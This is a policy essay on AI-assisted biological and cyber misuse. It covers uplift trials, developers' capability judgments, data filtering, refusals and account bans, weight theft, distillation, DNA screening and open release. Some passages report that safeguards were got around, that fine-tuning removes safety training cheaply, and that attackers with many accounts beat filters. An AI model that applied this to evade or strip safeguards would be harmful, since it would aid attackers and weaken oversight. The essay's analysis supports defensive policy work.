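*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early controlled test by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Fifteen groups of three planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a chatbot as well. Experts graded the plans and found no significant difference between the two sets in how workable they were. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 64 per cent of the time.

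With so few groups, the test could have detected only a large effect. It used models from the summer of 2023, and Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far those models were from being useful to an attacker. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should treat neither this study nor another early experiment as conclusive.

In 2025 Anthropic ran longer trials in which novices with access to Claude did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, but that such trials had involved as few as 8 to 10 people.

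In a larger study, Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and several universities, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants got about 5 per cent right with the internet alone and more than 17 per cent with several leading chatbots from mid-2025. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with the chatbots. Zhang and colleagues' figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds.

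On a test of practical virology problems, novices with chatbots scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for novices without them and 22.2 per cent for experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use chatbots, so the comparison favours the novices. The chatbots often scored higher on their own than when novices used them. Novices with chatbots lost their advantage over those without on one long task for which every participant received the key scientific paper, which suggests that chatbots had helped mainly by finding the right information. Nearly 90 per cent of those who used chatbots gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. However, all the tasks took place on a computer, so the results provide little evidence about whether the same people could have done the laboratory work.

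Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, their organisation, Active Site, brought 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into a laboratory for eight weeks. Each participant worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading chatbots with the safety filters switched off, while the rest could use only the internet.

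Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Chatbot users did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

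This result is weaker evidence against uplift than it first appears. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without chatbots and 40 per cent with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial also supplied a working laboratory and kept the tasks separate, so it did not test whether novices could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

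Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task and found that a lack of manual skill may have stopped fewer participants than the original analysis suggested. The task began with choices that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 chatbot users as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) finished the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had started the laboratory work with a plan that could succeed, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 12 in 29, or 41 per cent.

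Chatbots had often given the others wrong advice. If all 60 chatbot users who got as far as requesting materials had started with a workable plan, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose well were likely to be more capable in general, but it shows how much difference better advice on a single step might make.

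Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. However, AISI found that models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to complete a laboratory design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

Experts also disagree about how much novices' lack of skill protects against misuse. Biosecurity specialists often cite tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice, as a barrier. SecureBio scientists reject relying on it as a security strategy. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial offers some support for both views. More than half of the participants without chatbots learned to grow cells,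 which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher, but very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

The largest study so far returned to planning. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an Amazon model before its release, with 527 non-experts who wrote plans for a fictional attacker. About 140 of them worked on biological attacks and a similar number on chemical ones. Some had the model from the start, some had only the internet, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which was which. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19 per cent of the biological cases and 69 per cent of the chemical ones, yet the model gave no "material uplift" in either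 field. (It did for radiological weapons, and Amazon retrained it before release.)

An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. This rule guards against false alarms, but it could miss a model that helps a little with every step, which is the most dangerous case in the table above. The exercise also assigned the agent and the target. Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists could only estimate whether they would have worked.

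Most of these studies compare AI with the internet, but a developer may want to know what its own model adds to those already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of one dangerous virus. The trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result. Comparing new models with existing ones also has a drawback, because if each model only has to be little more dangerous than the last, small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no single trial would catch.

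### What developers conclude about their own models

Developers release new models every few months and cannot run an eight-week laboratory trial for each one, so they combine quicker tests with expert judgment. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating some of its models as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, without definite evidence that they could help a novice cause severe harm.

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower of its two thresholds, at which a model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. Three months earlier, Anthropic had written that the previous version, Mythos 5, could significantly help attackers with ample resources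 if it had no safeguards.

These judgments sound more alarming than the trials, partly because they concern much newer models. Hong and colleagues tested chatbots that are now more than a year old. But a company's judgment of its own product needs outside checks. The group MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment of Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to run more tests with human participants, develop new tests with outsiders and commission independent risk assessments. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for the higher threshold newer than one from May.

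Anthropic releases the model in two forms. The general version, Fable, has safeguards against biological misuse, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models. The danger to the public therefore depends both on what the model can do and on how well the safeguards and vetting work.

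### Hidden programmes and a treaty without inspectors

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) puts the number of cases at five, and Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) reports that they included state-backed research groups. The trials recruited novices, so even a perfect one would not measure what trained scientists like these users gain. The cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon, because research on how a pathogen spreads or evades immunity can serve vaccine development as well as weapons development.

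State programmes and small groups call for different defences. A lone attacker may fail for lack of information or materials, but a government can usually obtain both. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which concludes that other states mostly have to deter such programmes instead of blocking them. Deterrence requires knowing whom to punish, which cannot be established from the outbreak alone. Governments still disagree, for example, about how Covid-19 began. A state might also hesitate to use a contagious weapon that could reach its own people, but that risk would matter little to a group seeking mass death for its own sake.

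The main legal barrier to state programmes is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it allows states to keep dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that those purposes justify. Whether a state is violating the convention therefore often depends on its intent, which is hard to see from outside, and the convention has no inspectors. Negotiations over an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action.

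The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, who visit declared sites and can investigate alleged attacks. Inspections reduce the use of chemical weapons but do not eliminate it. Syria continued to use them after it joined the convention in 2013.

States have made serious mistakes about hidden biological weapons programmes, both missing real ones and believing in ones that did not exist. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest such programme in history. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. In 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim formed part of the case for invading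 Iraq, but it relied largely on a defector who had made the laboratories up.

AI could make it easier both to miss a real weapons programme and to mistake defensive work for one. Design work on a computer leaves fewer outward signs than a large laboratory, so a real programme could be harder to find in its early stages. A government that uses AI to predict which altered viruses would defeat its vaccines learns something an attacker would also want to know, and a rival has no inspectors to send to find out why it is doing the work. This makes the security dilemma especially severe, because the same research may protect one state and threaten another.

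AI companies' records are a new source of evidence, but governments do not have equal access to them. An American developer can see what foreign scientists ask its models and can warn the US government. A state accused on the basis of these records cannot easily check the allegation, and other governments have to decide whether to trust a company and a country that both have their own interests.

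## Proposals for limiting misuse across borders

An attacker who wants help from a frontier model needs one with the relevant skill, access to it, any materials the attack requires, and a target that is still vulnerable. Companies and governments have proposed measures to address each of these. Most depend on someone who can enforce them, such as a company that controls a model or a government that can inspect a supplier, and that authority usually ends at the company's own servers or at a national border.

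### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing documents on dangerous subjects from its training text. Developers already filter this text for quality and can do both at once. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter. A simple program searched each document for terms typical of dangerous biology and passed more than 90 per cent of documents without further checks. A small AI model then read the rest and decided which to discard, using less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training needed. Models trained on the filtered text knew much less about the dangerous topics than models trained on unfiltered text, and did as well on other subjects.

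Anyone who has a model's weights can try to restore the filtered-out knowledge by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a narrow set of examples. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Filtering pretraining data is a large improvement, but fine-tuning can undo it cheaply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that this costs less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text and the skill to use it. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of a family of biological models. As the models grew, the filtered versions gained only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting how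 mutations affect viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. However, further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time.

Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous material supplied with a question, for example by a search tool. The method therefore works best against people who could not have found the material themselves.

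Hacking ability is harder to filter out because it grows from ordinary programming skill. The Chinese company Moonshot provided a rare measurement when it released its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model's hacking ability rising with further training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage, and removed both from the training of the version it published. In Moonshot's test, a model must write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

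| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3. Moonshot aimed only to keep open weights from extending what AI can do in hacking, and it said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

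Outside tests are consistent with that claim, though they are not very reassuring. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new test networks. On one of them, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, which is too few attempts to tell which is better. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

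One company's restraint achieves little, as DeepSeek's score shows, because an attacker can download whichever open model is best at hacking. Filtering would therefore have to cover every comparable open model in every country where one is published.

### Refusals, filters and identity checks

Besides using refusals and filters, a company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can quickly change its rules and close the accounts of people who repeatedly try to misuse the model. In December, for example, Anthropic announced a ban on using Claude to research ways of breaking encryption, which applies to every customer. Martin writes that this followed reports that the US National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research.

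Filters depend heavily on what happens after a refusal. Suppose that 8.5 per cent of harmful requests get through, the rate in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, and that the company closes an account after one in five blocked requests. An attacker's chance *p* of succeeding before losing the account is then:

*p* = 0.085 + 0.915 × 0.8 × *p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.32

An attacker with one account fails about two times in three, but an attacker with ten accounts has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may never get through, but the example shows why a filter needs to be backed by identity checks.

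Identity checks also make tiered access possible. Under an arrangement like Anthropic's with Fable and Mythos, a vetted vaccine laboratory or security firm can do work that looks dangerous from outside. But a determined customer can hide its identity. *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests from China to American models and conceal who sent them. Developers also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them. An American company can hardly tell whether a foreign laboratory is genuine without help from the laboratory's host government, which may itself be the customer.

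Restricting access by nationality is easy to write into a rule, but nationality is a poor guide to intent. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, three days after releasing them. It has since released newer versions of both. The order covered people in allied countries who might have used the models to defend their networks, and it gave foreign governments a reason to prefer models that the US government cannot switch off.

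### Theft and imitation

None of these controls works against someone who has stolen the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five levels of protection. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to withstand the most capable states when they make the theft a priority. Developers can keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and limit how much data can leave the computers that hold them.

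Capping how much data can leave the system each day slows theft because the model file is so large. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 280 days to copy it unnoticed, while ordinary text answers would still fit within the limit. A thief who compressed the file, or an employee who carried out a disk, would need much less time. Meta's LLaMa leaked after its release to approved researchers, and better defences against hackers would not have prevented the leak.

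A hostile state can target the least protected developer, so one careless company can undermine the others' precautions. Companies that run their models in data centres abroad also need equal protection there.

Competitors without access to a model's weights can still train their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples for training a Chinese model. Distillation is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. It can't copy everything a leading model does, and the developer still needs computing power. But the new model can have some of the original's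 skills without its filters, monitoring or customer checks.

The American advisory, published in September 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation on an industrial scale. It alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that this was the core of their strategy. It also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. British and American officials had published tests of Kimi K3 by 23 July, so if the allegation is right, Moonshot used Fable 5's answers within about six weeks of Fable 5's release.

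China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations about AI distillation groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). China's private response was reportedly milder. According to AsiaOne, American officials had raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and made no concrete commitment, but said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft.

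The two sides also dispute how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The hacking results support the second view, at least for that skill. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might be the reason. If American models refuse most hacking requests, they produce few examples of hacking to copy. Three months later, K3.1 Pro more than doubled its predecessor's score, which Moonshot attributed to its own further training. If that account is right, stopping distillation would slow Chinese developers, but they could still develop this skill.

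The agencies recommended that American companies watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they learn, and subtly alter their answers to suspected imitators. Altering answers could harm honest customers whom a company wrongly suspects, since they would not know that their answers had become less reliable. Companies in one country also see only part of the traffic when requests pass through cloud services and resellers in several others. The risks are partly military, since Chinese defence researchers have used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems, according to the Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

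### DNA orders and a ban on AI-made biological weapons

Someone who gets dangerous biological advice from a model still needs materials. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. Screening works regardless of which model the buyer used or how its safeguards failed.

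Screening has been patchy. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The fragments were not a working virus, but the result showed that much of the industry would miss a buyer trying to avoid attention.

AI design tools also make screening harder, because they can propose proteins that might work like a known toxin but have quite different sequences. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous.

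A buyer can order synthetic DNA from a country that does not require screening, so strict rules in one country may send customers elsewhere. Governments would need common standards for suppliers and for the makers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory produce its own DNA. They would also have to share lists of dangerous sequences without letting attackers use them as a guide.

At a high-level UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The case for starting with such a ban is that rivals have a common interest in it, since a contagious weapon in the hands of a small group threatens Americans and Chinese alike,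 and neither government has to give up a capability it says it wants.

States that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention have already renounced biological weapons, however they are made. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has also required all states to keep these weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A new ban that only repeated these duties for AI would change little. An agreement could do more if it obliged governments to make developers test their models for dangerous biological capabilities, block harmful requests and report suspected weapons work to an authority that other countries trust.

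Open-weight models would be the hard part of the negotiation. A company that sells access to its model could easily comply with a duty to monitor users, but a company that gives its weights away could not, so the ban would have to either exempt open models or restrict them. Restrictions would hurt Chinese developers in particular. The ban also wouldn't reveal whether a government laboratory that runs a model on its own computers is working on a vaccine or a weapon. It would probably help most against private groups, since police in different countries could act on the same offence and exchange evidence.

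### Open release and the time left to prepare

Publishing a model's weights changes some safeguards much more than others.

| Safeguard | While the company keeps the weights | After open release |
|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | Customers have little chance to undo it | Retraining can undo it |
| Refusals | The company can improve them | Users can train them away |
| Filters and monitoring | The company can block requests and ban users | Private users can run the model without them |
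| Identity checks and tiers | The company chooses who gets which version | Anyone can download the model |
| Protection against theft | Essential | No longer relevant to that model |
| DNA screening and stronger defences | Work | Work equally well |

Open release also has security advantages, since a hospital or ministry can run the model privately and researchers can study it closely. But most of these controls no longer apply once a model is published, so the delay before open models match closed ones serves as a warning period. Defenders can use it to learn what the new models do and protect the systems those models put at risk, while the companies still control who uses them.

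AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November in simulated networks. The December results suggest that the gap has stayed roughly the same, since Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Mythos 5 appeared. Martin reports that Britain's NCSC expects open models to reach the level of today's best closed ones during 2027. The warning period also depends on whether very few companies, mostly Chinese, keep publishing their best models.

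Project Glasswing, Anthropic's initiative to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the largest attempt so far to use that time. It began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported more than 10,000 serious flaws and said that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had confirmed repairs for only 97.

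At that pace, maintainers would have repaired fewer than 500 of the 1,596 by the time K3.1 Pro's weights appeared in November. The real number is probably higher, because many of the reports were only weeks old in May and repair sped up later in the year, as the Linux project's thousand fixes in a month suggest.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. The argument for secrecy is that publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how serious the flaws are or how well the programme works, and Anthropic both runs the programme and sells the model.

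Giving only some defenders early access puts the others at a disadvantage. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and required each to meet its security standards first. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating its terms at that point. Repairs to widely used software protect people everywhere, but a country whose water system runs on locally written software gains little unless its own engineers have access. Wider access would bring in more defenders but also make the model more likely to reach an attacker.

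### Making attacks do less harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread. They trace harm from a capability's development through its spread and use to the initial harm and wider impact. Most AI policy acts on development and spread. Adaptation takes these as given and acts on the later stages, where it can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage.

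Agreements on prosecuting criminals abroad may discourage a group from using AI tools to attack a power grid, and AI tools that detect intruders may stop an attack from succeeding. If an attack succeeds anyway, spare equipment and a practised repair plan can shorten the power cut from weeks to hours. Early detection of outbreaks, better ventilation, vaccines and protective equipment would similarly help against biological attacks. These measures also help against natural epidemics, ordinary criminals and storms, so they are useful even if no AI-assisted attack occurs.

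The main difficulties are time and money. Governments can order a company to change a model this week, but replacing the control systems of a water network takes years. The benefit of preventing harm is also hard to see, and budgets for prevention tend to shrink after a crisis. Richer countries can adapt faster, which may push attackers towards poorer ones. Because infections and malicious software cross borders, weak defences in one country can endanger others.

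### Keeping the capability scarce or adapting to its spread

The case for non-proliferation, or keeping the capability scarce, is strongest for biological weapons. A single successful attack could kill millions, so a defence that usually works may not be enough. A company that withholds a model can also publish it later, but it cannot take back a model it has published. Even imperfect, temporary control can be useful. If only a few hundred people in the world both want to cause a pandemic and lack the knowledge to do it, keeping the best advice from most of them for a few years could prevent one.

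Bernardi and colleagues argue that falling costs make AI capabilities harder to restrict over time. Training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. A rule that restricts a fixed level of capability would therefore have to cover more people each year, eventually including private citizens. It would also keep students and doctors from useful knowledge about disease. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI.

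In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that non-proliferation would need extraordinary surveillance and international agreement, and that a single leak could still defeat it. A society that had relied on it would then have few defences against the capability, because it had kept the tools from most of the people who could have built those defences. They also doubt that a model can identify misuse well, because it rarely has the context. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same from a marketer as from a fraudster, whereas the recipient's email system can check where the message came from. Clement Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, made a similar point about unequal access at the UN meeting. He called the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including that between attackers and defenders, the biggest risk.

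If defenders are not ready when a capability is openly released, society is exposed until they are. For example, if defenders get access five months before open release but need twelve months to prepare, the exposure lasts seven months. Delaying release by three more months or preparing three months faster would each shorten it to four. Supporters of non-proliferation doubt that defenders can prepare quickly enough, or that defences against some attacks would ever be complete. Supporters of adaptation doubt that anyone can delay release by much.

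Both doubts concern facts that researchers can partly measure. An open model has now matched a closed one at hacking about five months later, even though its developer tried to remove some of that skill. This favours adaptation. Evidence that the gap was widening would strengthen the other side, as would an agreement among the few developers of leading open models to hold back the most dangerous ones. The slow repair of the flaws found through Project Glasswing partly supports both views, since it shows that defenders need more time and more help.

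Safeguards that survive open release would also help limit misuse. Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of restoring a filtered skill in protein models rose with the size of the model. If the cost kept rising in proportion, restoring the skill in a model a thousand times larger than their biggest would cost about $80,000, which would deter many lone attackers but no government. Nobody has tested this at that size, and language models may behave differently.

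The best way to limit the misuse of AI for biological weapons depends largely on what novices can do in a laboratory with current models. If trials showed that good advice now enables many of them to complete every step, keeping that advice scarce would be justified even if it had serious drawbacks, because vaccines and ventilation take years to put in place. If novices still failed because they lacked materials, screening all DNA synthesis orders would do more good than restricting models, and would not require the United States and China to agree on who may publish AI models.

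## Why capabilities and behaviour are hard to foresee

Safeguards against misuse work best when developers know what their models can do, but developers cannot predict exactly which abilities the next model will have, and their tests give an incomplete picture of the models they already have. They also cannot infer from a model's abilities how it will behave when it works alone for hours or days, as several companies discovered in 2026.

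### Scaling laws and sudden gains

Developers can predict one property of a future model very accurately: how well it will guess the next word of a text. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and its error is larger the less probability it gave to the word that actually follows. Developers call the average error over a large body of text the loss. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word, then:

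loss = average of −ln(*p*)

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute *C* grows, provided developers enlarge the model and its training text in suitable proportion:

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 2.0 would fall to 1.78, and the probability the model typically gives to the correct word would rise from 13.5 to about 17 per cent. Later researchers added a floor to the formula, because some of what people write is unpredictable even for a perfect model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used a curve of this kind to forecast GPT-4's loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

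The loss is an average over every kind of text, from recipes to court judgments, so it gives little indication of whether a model has learned to find software flaws or troubleshoot an experiment. Tasks like these also take many steps and, as in AISI's network tests, one failed step can ruin the whole attempt. For a task of ten steps, without retries:

| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Chance of completing the task |
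|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 of 10 | 3% |
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 of 10 | 60% |

Someone who counts only finished tasks would see the model go from failing almost every time to succeeding often, even though its accuracy on each step had improved much less.

Researchers at first treated such jumps as a property of the models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, failed almost completely at adding three-digit numbers, while larger ones could often do it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. In one large collection of tests, more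 than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. With partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size.

Giving models partial credit on a task makes their progress easier to forecast, but an exploit that is 90% correct does not breach a network. To use partial scores as a warning, an evaluator has to choose the right partial measure in advance and know roughly how accurate a model must be before whole attacks start to succeed. For biological weapons, that accuracy threshold is mostly guesswork because nobody can test the whole task.

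Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such gains are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Prompting can cause them as well as size. Models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. Kaplan's curve also leaves out post-training and the extra computing time that models now use before they answer. The inputs to progress are uncertain too. The report estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and that developers' efficiency in using it improves between twofold and sixfold a year. Over three years, efficiency would therefore improve between 8-fold and 216-fold. Abrupt changes also continue, such as the sudden success of OpenAI's models on AISI's hardest test network.

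### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. In January 2025 Long Phan and colleagues made a looser prediction when they introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of very hard questions from many academic fields.

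| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (AI experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Best score on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025 | "Plausible" that it exceeds 50% | About 40% without tools, close to 50% with them |

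Phan and colleagues came closest, perhaps because they had seen how quickly models mastered earlier tests. The best model in their paper scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, although that model could use tools.

Exam scores have been a poor guide to when models can do paid work. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent, when leading models with tools could already answer more than a third of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

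The success rate was so close to zero that forecasters had almost nothing to extrapolate from. But Mazeika and colleagues also compared the agents' work with one another's, and on this finer measure newer agents did steadily better, even though nearly all their projects still failed. Schaeffer and colleagues would expect this pattern.

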